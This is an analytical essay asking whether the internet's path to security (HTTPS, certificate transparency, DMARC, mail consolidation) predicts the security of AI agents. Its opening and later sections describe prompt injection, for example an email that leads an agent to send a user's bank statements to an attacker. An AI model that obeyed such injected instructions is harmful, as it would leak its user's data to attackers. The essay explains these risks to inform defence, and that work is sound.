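# Did the internet become secure, and does its history predict the security of AI agents?

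## What "secure" means and four ways security improves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files and web pages, run code, send messages or spend money. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as though the user had written them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight emails. One email contains an attacker's instructions, which lead the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

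People who build and study agents often compare them with the early internet, and not only on security. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, Mallik Tatipamula and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, drew seven lessons for AI from the internet's success, none of which is security. When the comparison is applied to security, the argument is that agents are insecure today, as the early internet was, and will become secure, as the internet did. Both the claim that the internet became secure and the prediction that agents will are disputed.

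### Three positions on the comparison

Dodson, a web developer, makes the hopeful case clearly in the post *Clawdbot's Missing Layers*. In 1994, when Pizza Hut began taking orders online, typing a card number into a website seemed crazy, but by 2004 it was normal. Dodson credits several layers of protection added in those years, none of which was enough alone: encryption, certificate authorities (bodies that vouch for a website's identity), an industry standard for handling card data, chargebacks that reverse a bad payment, and consumer law. Dodson expects agents to follow the same path once they have narrow permissions, records of what they did and ways to undo it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a research paper, compares four open-source agents and reaches a similar view. Each agent had only some of the protections that operating systems already use, so combining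 them would improve security without new research.

Steve Newman is less hopeful. In *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* (2025), he compares agents with an operating system on which any program could do anything to any data. Windows 95 had to run software written for its predecessors, and closing off access would have broken thousands of programs, so Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time. When antivirus programs began looking for files that had grown longer, the "Chernobyl" virus hid its code in unused space inside files, and by one estimate it infected sixty million computers. Microsoft never repaired the design, but built a separate system, Windows NT, and spent years moving users to it. Newman sees developers of agents blocking tricks one by one in the same way. He considers their position worse because engineers in 1995 already knew how to design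 a secure operating system, while nobody knows the equivalent for AI "even in principle". Trent (2026), in *We Are Building AI Agents Faster Than We Can Secure Them*, similarly complains that companies are repeating their cloud-computing mistakes, only faster.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician and cryptographer, doubts that the internet became secure. In a 2008 talk, *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure*, he held that people cannot build secure systems and could not live with them if they did. The internet was nevertheless safe enough to use. He told Communications of the ACM in 2019 that companies and police were keeping online crime "within bounds", and that this would continue without a radical redesign. He also expected a devastating attack or accident eventually, so he prioritised backups and quick recovery over perfect defence. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that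 Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepted much of this but worried that it would stop being true once computers act on their own in the physical world, where a failure can cost lives. This worry already applies to some AI agents.

### Three meanings of "secure"

Part of this disagreement is about what "secure" means. It can mean that an attack no longer works, that the attack works but costs more than it earns, or that the attack is profitable but the losses stay small enough for the victims to tolerate.

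These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An online shop with sales of $50 million a year has an agent that answers customers' e-mail and can issue refunds of $200. Attackers send it messages with hidden instructions, and one message in 1,000 succeeds. In the table, only the cost of a message and what the agent can reach change.

| Situation | Does the attack work? | Does it pay? | Can the shop bear the loss? |
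|---|---|---|---|
| A message costs the attacker $1 | Yes | No: $1,000 spent to gain $200 | Yes, since few will try |
| A message costs 1 cent, and attackers send 500,000 a year | Yes | Yes: $10 spent to gain $200 | Yes: $100,000, or 0.2% of sales |
| A message costs $1, and the agent can open a customer database that a thief could sell for $500 | Yes | No: $1,000 spent to gain $500 | No: one leak costs the shop $20 million |

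The attack success rate is the same in every row. In the last row, a thief would stay away, but a spy or a vandal might be willing to spend $1,000. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) describes roughly the move from the first row to the second. An AI attacker can try thousands of paths and discard the failures with little effort, so a defence that relied on the attacker's limited time gets weaker even if it doesn't change.

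Developers have largely stopped promising the strictest kind of security. OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security group OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Newman measures agents against the strict standard, while Odlyzko would accept tolerable losses. Dodson's list mixes the meanings. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading a card number, while a chargeback only moves the loss off the customer after a thief has used one.

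### Why the early internet lacked security

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a US Defense Department network that began running in 1969 and let research computers share resources. Its users were a small, mostly academic community. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts that they considered strong barriers between users futile and harmful to the free flow of information. They knew that hostile people existed, but "we thought we could exclude them", the MIT scientist David Clark recalled in a Washington Post article quoted by the blog post *Internet of Crime?* (2015). But outsiders got in early on. *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973) warned other users of the network about easily guessed passwords and dial-in lines that required no identification. Two high school students in Los Angeles had already obtained one system's administrator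 password.

The network's protocols, the open rules that let any computer join and exchange data, relied on the same trust. Every packet of data carries the address it supposedly came from, but TCP/IP, the basic pair of internet protocols, had no way to check it. Around the end of the 1980s, the security researcher Steven Bellovin showed that attackers could therefore pose as a trusted machine and run commands on another without proving who they were. The 1982 e-mail standard also had no way to authenticate senders. Engineers added authentication later in separate documents to avoid breaking existing mail systems (CircleID, 2008).

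### Externalities and network effects

Engineers knew about these gaps long before anyone closed them, and some are still open. The best-known explanation is economic. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. Two ideas from that paper matter for every case in this history.

An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the party whose choice caused it. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might gladly spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics* compares an insecure computer to a coal fire whose smoke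 drifts over the neighbours. An agent that attackers can hijack and turn on strangers would cause the same kind of harm, and its owner would have the same weak incentive to prevent it.

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In such markets the leader tends to win nearly all the customers, and those who have built their work around its product find it expensive to switch. Vendors therefore gain more from being early than from being careful. Anderson describes their strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and argues that it is rational, though critics faulted Bill Gates for it. Vendors also have to attract outside developers, and strict security makes those developers' work harder. So vendors ship platforms with little protection, and by the time they want to add more, thousands of programs rely on the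 lack of restrictions.

This explains Windows 95 rather well, but it complicates Newman's account of the fix. Windows NT had a sound design that included access controls, but Anderson wrote in 2001 that these were often irrelevant, because most applications either ran with full administrator privileges or needed dangerously powerful services switched on.

Network effects also slow down repairs. The first organisation to adopt a secure protocol may get almost no benefit, because the benefit depends on others adopting it too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of DNSSEC, a set of extensions that lets computers verify entries in the internet's directory of names. DNSSEC works and has existed since 2005, but its adoption is still below ten per cent.

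### Four causes of improvement

When internet security has improved, the explanations on offer usually come down to four causes.

Protocol redesign changes the rules systems follow to communicate or handle data, for example by adding encryption to the web's transfer protocol. It can stop an attack from working altogether, but only where people adopt the new rules.

An institution is a body or standing arrangement that sets rules, shares information or responds to incidents. Examples include the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most internet protocols, and national centres that coordinate responses to attacks. Institutions help with the problem of going first by giving many organisations a common plan and sometimes a common deadline.

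Liability is a rule, in law or contract, that decides who pays when security fails. It directly addresses externalities by shifting the cost back to somebody who could have prevented the failure. Varian proposed this approach for the traffic floods, charging the operators of the networks where the traffic starts and letting them put pressure on their own customers.

Market consolidation is the concentration of users or traffic in a few firms. Such a firm can become a gatekeeper, with so many others depending on it that it can impose a security rule on them. If the maker of a popular browser shows a warning on every unencrypted page, website owners have to respond. The network effects that rewarded firms for releasing software carelessly also create firms powerful enough to reverse that practice, although nothing obliges them to try.

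The causes overlap in practice. A bank that bears the cost of fraud may pay for a redesign, and a gatekeeper may enforce a standard that an institution wrote. The question for each case is which cause the improvement required.

### Two tests for giving credit

The timing test is to look for what changed just before the figures did. It is easy to apply and rules out causes that came too late, but it can mislead badly. Around 2000, the internet was plagued by large destructive worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In 2002 Gates ordered Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and about a year later the destructive worms stopped. The timing suggests that the order stopped them, but Bellovin gives another explanation in *35 Years of Defending the Internet*. Attackers had discovered that they could make money from hacked computers, and a worm that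 shut down the internet would interfere with that. Bellovin says software quality did start to improve in those years. But theft was growing in place of the destructive worms, and Bellovin rates the internet's exposure to attack as "very high" both before 2003 and in the five years after.

The comparison test is to check whether places without the change improved too. In Anderson's example of cash machine fraud, when a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The banks were in the same business, so the difference in liability is a strong candidate for the cause. Countries differ in many other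 ways, so the comparison isn't proof, but it is better evidence than the timing of a change alone.

Often there is only enough evidence to apply the timing test. For web encryption, Bucknall and colleagues credit free certificates, browser warnings and a US government mandate. These came close together, so we cannot tell from timing alone how much each contributed.

### When an analogy predicts

AI agents could resemble the early internet and still turn out differently, so the internet's history is evidence about agents only where the causes that drove it also affect agents.

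OpenAI likened prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and concluded that everyone should learn how to navigate the risk. The programmer Simon Willison, answering an earlier version of the comparison by OpenAI's security chief, doubted that average users ever learned to avoid viruses. If Willison is right, something else reduced the virus problem, and teaching users about prompt injection would repeat a measure that helped little.

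Both histories share network effects as a cause. Bucknall and colleagues examine the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Within about 15 months it had over 70,000 potential servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. The internet needed about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Repairs have also been difficult, as they were on the internet. In March 2025 the protocol gained an optional way for agents to obtain permission to use restricted servers, and many developers implemented it incorrectly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that found flaws in 96.6% of the servers tested. The specification switched to another method that November but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. This suggests that security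 fixes for agents will spread slowly unless somebody pushes them.

This does not mean that the fixes will exist. In the internet cases that Bucknall and colleagues collect, engineers had a working fix, but people were slow to adopt it. Many weaknesses of agents have no robust fix, as Newman also objects. Bucknall and colleagues also note a difference that could help defenders. Human gullibility changes little over decades, but developers replace the models inside agents every few months, and a new model can make every agent that uses it more resistant to attack or give them all new weaknesses.

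## Web encryption: from under half of page loads to nearly all

Few protections on the internet have spread as far as web encryption. Netscape, then the leading browser company, created HTTPS in the mid-1990s so that people could send card numbers to online shops. Twenty years later, most page loads still did not use it, but about five years after that, almost all did. Engineers improved the protocol, but a working version had existed throughout, so its invention can't explain the sudden rise.

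### What HTTPS protects

When someone opens a page without encryption, every network between the browser and the website can read the page and alter it. Whoever runs the wifi in a café could copy a password or insert malicious code. HTTPS prevents this in four steps:

1. The website sends the browser a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key. Anyone may know the public key, but only the site holds the private key that matches it.
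2. The browser checks that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate, that the name matches the address and that the certificate has not expired.
3. The website signs part of the exchange with its private key. An impostor who had merely copied the certificate could not do this.
4. The browser and the website agree on a secret key, which they use to encrypt everything they send and to detect any changes.

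A certificate authority is an organisation that checks whether the applicant for a certificate controls the site's name. It uses its root certificate to sign an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate to sign each site's certificate. Browsers come with a list of root certificates, and accept a site only if they can follow the chain of signatures back to a root on that list (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*).

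Forty-three organisations own the certificate authorities in Chrome's programme, and in general any of these authorities can issue a certificate for any website. A bank therefore gains little by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker can target a careless one. The resulting harm is an externality of the kind Anderson described, because it falls on the bank and its customers, who may never have dealt with the careless authority.

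HTTPS secures the connection to a website but doesn't ensure that the website is honest. Most certificates confirm only that the applicant controls a domain name. A criminal who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, and victims' passwords then travel to the criminal over an encrypted connection. This is one reason phishing has continued despite the spread of HTTPS. Encryption in transit also doesn't protect data after it arrives, for example if a shop keeps its customer records on a badly protected server.

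### How adoption rose

For more than a decade, Google has published the share of Chrome page loads that use HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts this share at about 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, depending on the platform. It has hardly changed since. The figure counts page loads rather than websites, so a few very popular sites have a large effect on it.

Before 2015, a site owner usually had to buy a certificate, prove control of the domain name, install the file by hand, and repeat the process before the certificate expired. Online shops had a reason to do this because the card industry required encryption for card numbers sent over the internet. A newspaper or blog had much less reason, because tampering would mostly harm its readers.

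Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and removed most of the work of getting them. Its ACME protocol lets software on the web server obtain a certificate without human help. The software requests a certificate for example.org, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random string. The software puts the string at an agreed address on the site or in the site's domain name system (DNS) records. If Let's Encrypt finds the string there, it issues the certificate. The software renews the certificate in the same way every few months.

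Josh Aas and colleagues reported in a 2019 paper that Let's Encrypt had issued over 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January of that year. It had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted authorities combined. Many of those names belong to sites that hardly anyone visits, so these figures don't show how much of the rise in encrypted page loads Let's Encrypt caused.

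The timing test helps a little here. Several other changes came in the same few years:

| Date | Change or measurement |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google begins to rank encrypted pages slightly higher in search results |
| September 2014 | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, gives free encryption to about 2 million sites |
| June 2015 | The US government orders federal agencies to use HTTPS on public websites by the end of 2016 |
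| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public |
| April 2016 | WordPress.com extends encryption to more than a million customer sites, using Let's Encrypt |
| September 2016 | Google reports that over half of page loads in desktop Chrome use HTTPS |
| January 2017 | Chrome begins to label unencrypted pages that ask for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels all unencrypted pages "Not secure" |

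The labels came too late to explain how encryption passed half of page loads in desktop Chrome. They may well have helped with the later rise, especially since Google announced them months ahead, which gave site owners time to prepare. The government order covered only federal websites, which carry a small part of the web's traffic. Free certificates and the decisions of large firms are more likely explanations for the early rise, but the dates can't separate their effects because they depended on each other. WordPress.com could encrypt a million sites because certificates had become free and automatic, and the site owners didn't have to do anything because the company made the change for them.

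### Where the same causes were missing

DNSSEC, a set of extensions for checking the internet's directory of names, has spread slowly compared with HTTPS. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, recalls that the White House budget office gave federal agencies until December 2009 to adopt it. Agencies had official guidance and a pilot to practise on, but nearly seventeen years later, government scans still find federal names without it. DNSSEC had a standard and a mandate, but no major browser ever turned visitors away from a site that lacked it. This suggests that a standard and a mandate are not enough for wide adoption, though DNSSEC is also easy to misconfigure and has less obvious benefits for site owners than HTTPS.

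The other comparison is within HTTPS itself. Private sites, such as a company's intranet or the settings page of a home router, lag well behind public ones. Thompson and colleagues found that HTTPS covered 84% of Chrome page loads on Linux overall, but nearly 97% once they left out private sites. On Windows the figure rose from 95% to 98%. The explanation lies in how authorities check names. Millions of home networks use the address 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate. Chrome put its "Not secure" label on private pages too, but owners had no easy way to respond. A warning seems to work best when the fix is cheap. (Private sites also face fewer attackers and don't need to impress strangers, which probably explains part of the gap.)

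Cheap certificates did not bring encryption to every public site either. The encrypted share of page loads stayed flat after 2020, even though certificates were still free and the labels remained. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies behind much of the remaining unencrypted traffic and concluded that many had not given the switch attention, though it was not especially hard. Many of these sites used an unencrypted address only to redirect visitors to an encrypted one. The redirect happens too quickly for anyone to notice a label, but an attacker on the network can hijack it and send the visitor elsewhere.

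### Chrome's default warning

In October 2026 Chrome's developers replaced the label for public sites with a request for permission, which the browser now shows before it opens an unencrypted connection. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people often overlook a passive label, which also appears only after the browser has exposed their data. The request lets them turn back before that happens.

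Google could have turned on Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites for everyone earlier, but people learn to click through a warning they see constantly. Google first offered the warning as an option in 2022. In 2025 it turned the warning on by default for a small percentage of users and counted how often it appeared. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. The numbers were low because Chrome left out private sites and did not repeat the warning for an unencrypted site that someone visited regularly. In April 2026, Google was due to turn the warning on for the more than one billion people who had opted in to Chrome's enhanced protection, six months before everyone else.

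This warning is a secure default, a protection that stays on unless someone turns it off. It became practical only because almost every site already used HTTPS. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, users would have seen it far more often. Google therefore had to wait for free certificates and large hosts to move most sites to HTTPS before it could put strong pressure on the rest.

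### How browser makers discipline certificate authorities

Encrypting more pages would have achieved much less if attackers could easily obtain false certificates. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that worked for Google's websites. According to the security firm Fox-IT, which investigated, attackers used that certificate against about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar found the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. The intrusion became public in late August, when Chrome showed a Gmail user in Iran a warning because DigiNotar was not on the browser's built-in list of authorities that Google used. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

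Chrome caught the forgery only because Google had built in special protection for its own sites. Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency to let other site owners notice forgeries. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. The browser rejects certificates that lack receipts. The logs use a mathematical structure in which any change to an old entry alters a short published summary, so a log's operator can't delete an entry unnoticed. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. This makes a false certificate very hard to hide, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. Chrome required logging for all new certificates from April 2018.

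In 2015 Google found through the logs that staff at Symantec, a much larger authority, had issued test certificates for Google's own names without permission. Outsiders searched further and found more problems, and in March 2017 Google's engineers accused Symantec of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated. It had issued over 30% of all valid certificates in 2015, so removing it overnight, as browser makers had done with DigiNotar, would have broken a large part of the web. Google instead phased out its trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, and Chrome dropped the last of the old certificates in October 2018, about nineteen months after the accusation.

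By 2026 browser makers could act within hours. On 17 October a researcher told them that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had used too little randomness to generate the private keys of eight intermediate certificates. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that anyone could therefore have forged a certificate for any website. *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the keys took less than a second to recover. To prove the flaw, the researcher signed the message "We have a problem here" with all eight keys.

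Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, recorded that Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on the day of the report, Apple's devices two days later and Microsoft's products the day after that. Chrome's users did not have to restart the browser. But many other programs never check for withdrawn certificates, and these stayed exposed until somebody updated them. Jackson's list of affected software included the programming language Go and Python's certificate package, which both had fixes by 20 October, and the widely used JavaScript system Node.js, which was still waiting for one. Apple's computers also come with a copy of curl, a command-line download tool, that kept accepting the certificates.

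In all three cases, browser makers responded by rejecting certificates: all of DigiNotar's at once, Symantec's old ones in stages, and, in eMudhra's case, those of the eight compromised intermediates. An authority that browsers reject has almost nothing left to sell, so browser makers could punish a careless one without a lawsuit or a new law. The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody obliges browser makers to use their power well.

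### The December 2026 warning about cryptography

Certificates rely on arithmetic that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but computing the private key from the public key should take an impossibly long time. P-256, one of the most common types of key, uses an elliptic curve and 256-bit numbers, and the best published attack on it using an ordinary computer takes roughly 2^128 steps. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break both P-256 and P-384, which uses larger numbers, so the US standards body NIST has published "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics.

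On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators and suppliers of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to these replacements. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography in current use. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said that the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a threat that is immediate but not yet widespread. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then backed the call to upgrade.

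The agencies didn't name the affected algorithms, so cryptographers had to guess. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go language's cryptography libraries, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He based this on several details of the advisory. The NSA asked operators to look for every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, which points to P-256 and a related family of curves, and it did not include RSA, an older type of key, among the problems. It also permitted a mixed old-and-new method of agreeing on keys that it had previously opposed, apparently because that method is already widely available. It mentioned no leap in quantum computing, which suggests the attack runs on ordinary computers.

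Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, was more cautious. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* he pointed out that earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. He thought the NSA might be urging haste simply because AI was getting better at mathematics and the government knew from experience how slowly it replaces its own systems.

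A day later, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authority keys that use P-256. Hurst then wrote that the rule supported Valsorda's reading, though nobody had disclosed what the advance was. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was also moving away from the standard, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

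Hurst found that the rule would affect 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 owners. He estimates that about 23% of all unexpired website certificates depend on one of them, while Google estimates about 25%. Google's own authority accounts for 15.2 of Hurst's 23 percentage points. Google is therefore imposing most of the disruption on itself, which makes it more likely that the company has seen something serious. The rule doesn't affect Let's Encrypt because its authority keys already use P-384. Most site owners will notice nothing, since their hosting company will install a new certificate at the next renewal.

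The rule so far applies only to authorities' keys, not to those of individual websites. An attacker who recovered a website's key could impersonate that site, but one who recovered an authority's key could impersonate any site. Valsorda and Hurst both stress that adding stronger keys is not enough while browsers still accept the weak ones, because an attacker can forge a certificate of the old type. Somebody has to withdraw trust from the old keys, and a browser maker can do that for a large part of the web at once. Chrome's plan gives authorities 102 days, while federal agencies have had nearly seventeen years since the DNSSEC deadline.

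Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards on 30 November, and some early coverage linked the NSA's warning to it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the new discovery valid and separate from that attack, and said it concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They said the post-quantum standards were unaffected and promised to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. A day later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that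 the companies are keeping their methods secret.

### Identity and permission for AI agents

Agents already use HTTPS to fetch web pages, but they need more than it provides. A shop may want to know which company's agent is placing an order. An e-mail service has to know which user sent the agent and what that user allows it to do. Establishing who the company or user is is called authentication, and deciding what the agent may do is called authorisation.

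The Model Context Protocol handles authorisation through OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons. To give an agent access to e-mail, for example, the user approves a request at the e-mail service, which then gives the agent a token, a string of characters that grants limited access. Since June 2025 the protocol has required each token to specify the server it is for, so that a malicious server can't reuse it elsewhere. But the November 2025 version still left authorisation optional, and its rules did not cover tool servers running on the user's own computer.

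Cloudflare and others have developed Web Bot Auth, a scheme for authenticating agents to websites. The company behind an agent publishes a public key and signs the agent's requests, and websites can check the signatures. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. Cloudflare's instructions that year called for Ed25519 keys, which belong to the related family of 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects are vulnerable. If he is right, Web Bot Auth, one of the first identity systems for agents, will need new keys almost as soon as it comes into use.

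Agents already have standards bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025, and that December Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, with OpenAI among the founders. NIST started its own programme on agent standards in early 2026. This is quick compared with the web, where browser makers and certificate authorities founded their joint forum in 2005, about ten years after HTTPS appeared.

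Enforcement is less certain for AI agents. Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites and could turn away agents that don't sign their requests. This would protect websites from anonymous agents, but it would do little for a user whose own agent an attacker has misled. For protecting users, the closest equivalent to a browser maker is a company with a popular assistant, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It could refuse to connect to any tool server that lacks proper authorisation, and tool makers who wanted to reach its users would have to comply. But the company also wants as many tools as possible, and strict rules drive developers away, as Anderson observed of earlier platforms.

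Even a determined company would reach only part of the market. Most people browse the web with one of a few browsers, but any developer can build an agent from a model and some free software. In the eMudhra case, the big browsers were safe within three days, while the programs that lagged included Node.js and curl, the kind of software developers use to build agents. A rule inside ChatGPT or Claude would similarly miss the agents that people build for themselves.

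Strict enforcement would also not stop prompt injection, just as a valid certificate does not stop fraud. An agent may connect over HTTPS to its user's genuine e-mail account, with a token the user approved and a signature the service checked. A message in the inbox can still come from an attacker, and the agent will read it while holding all of the user's permissions.

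## E-mail: fewer forged messages, continuing fraud

By 2015 engineers had published a full set of tools for detecting forged e-mail senders. Most domains made little use of them until 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring them for bulk mail. Forging an address has become harder since then, but American victims reported larger losses to business e-mail fraud in 2025 than in 2023 or 2024.

### One forged message, three checks

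An e-mail carries two sender addresses. Mail servers use one, the envelope address, when they pass a message along or return one they can't deliver. The recipient sees only the other, in the "From" line. Under the original protocol, the sender filled in both, and they did not have to match, which was useful for forwarding mail. The receiving server checked neither, so anyone could write any address in the "From" line.

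Suppose a criminal wants to send a false invoice from billing@example.com, the address of a real supplier. The criminal owns another domain, crook.example, and sends the message from a server there.

The first check is SPF (Sender Policy Framework, 2006). A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on that list. But SPF uses the domain in the envelope address. The criminal put crook.example there and included the sending server in that domain's list, so the invoice passes.

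DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail, 2007) adds a digital signature that covers the text and the "From" line. Without example.com's private key, the criminal leaves the invoice unsigned or signs it as crook.example. The receiving server can't treat a missing signature as proof of forgery, because some honest senders don't sign their mail.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, 2015) requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The invoice's "From" line shows example.com, but the invoice passed only as crook.example, so it fails DMARC. The receiving server then looks up how example.com's owner wants failures handled. The setting "none" means deliver the message as usual, "quarantine" means treat it as spam, and "reject" means refuse it.

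The supplier therefore chooses the setting, while its customers would pay the false invoice, which is another externality. But a supplier that chooses "reject" could block its own mail if it forgot to list the company that sends its newsletters. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, therefore recommend starting with "none", reading the reports that DMARC can send to a domain's owner, and switching to "reject" once legitimate mail passes. They also warn about partial settings. If the owner protects example.com but not its subdomains, the criminal can write from an invented address at support.example.com.

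### What the 2024 rules changed

Before 2019, studies cited by Länge and colleagues found DMARC records on fewer than 5% of domains. In 2022, Google started requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses, and its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reported that unauthenticated messages fell by 75%. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required anyone sending them 5,000 or more messages a day to use SPF and DKIM and to publish a DMARC record. Microsoft followed in May 2025. In November 2025, Gmail began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

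Google said that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, reported these figures in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Not all unauthenticated messages are forged, and part of the drop must come from honest senders who added missing records, so forgeries may have fallen by much more or much less than 65%.

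DMARC records spread quickly. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records on 29.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains in 2023, 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. But only 22.9% of the domains used "quarantine" or "reject". Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) found 458,467 domains with a record in July 2026, and fewer than half of them enforced it on all their mail. The most common record, which 58,064 domains had copied exactly, was set to "none" and gave no address for reports, so it has no effect on forged mail and the owner receives no reports.

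The strictest arrangement, a "reject" policy for all mail with reporting turned on, is even rarer. Länge and colleagues found it on 13.1% of the 100,000 most popular domains in April 2025 and 14.8% that December. About nine in ten domains stayed in the same category of protection over those eight months.

Google and Yahoo required domain owners to publish the record but accepted a setting of "none", and a large share of owners did only that. This is better evidence of a gatekeeper's influence than the timing alone, because the same owners could also have chosen a stricter setting that no one required, and many did not. A stricter rule would probably have produced more enforcement, but also more lost mail from senders who had made mistakes.

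### Why large mailbox operators filter well

Google and Microsoft could impose such rules because many organisations had stopped running their own mail servers. Berezin found that 44.6% of mail-receiving domains among the top million ran their own in 2016, but only 22.4% did in July 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8% of these domains, Microsoft for 16.8%, and the next largest named provider for 1.9%.

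Consolidation also helps with spam, including phishing, the use of messages that pretend to come from a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or other personal details. A small company with its own server might receive three copies of a new phishing message, which would give its administrator little evidence to work with, while Gmail might receive a million. Once a few hundred people have marked the message as spam, Google can remove the other copies and block the same links and servers for all its users. Each additional customer gives the operator more data for detecting later attacks.

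Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). At that rate, up to 15 million a day could still get through. Google also can't count unwanted messages that get through unnoticed. Filtering software improved over the same years, so consolidation is probably only part of the explanation.

It also has drawbacks. Berezin points out that an outage or a mistaken filtering rule at either company now affects a large share of the world's mail, and that operators of new independent servers have trouble getting their messages accepted.

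### Payment as the weak point of spam

Filters reduce the number of people who see spam, but spammers can cheaply send more. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that would be hardest for spammers to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, partly by running and monitoring the software that sends spam from hijacked computers. Their own software then visited the advertised sites and grouped them into 45 sales programmes for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

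The researchers also attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card each time to trace which bank received the money. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases and completed 56, and all but seven of the completed orders arrived. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This figure assumes that every site in a sales programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

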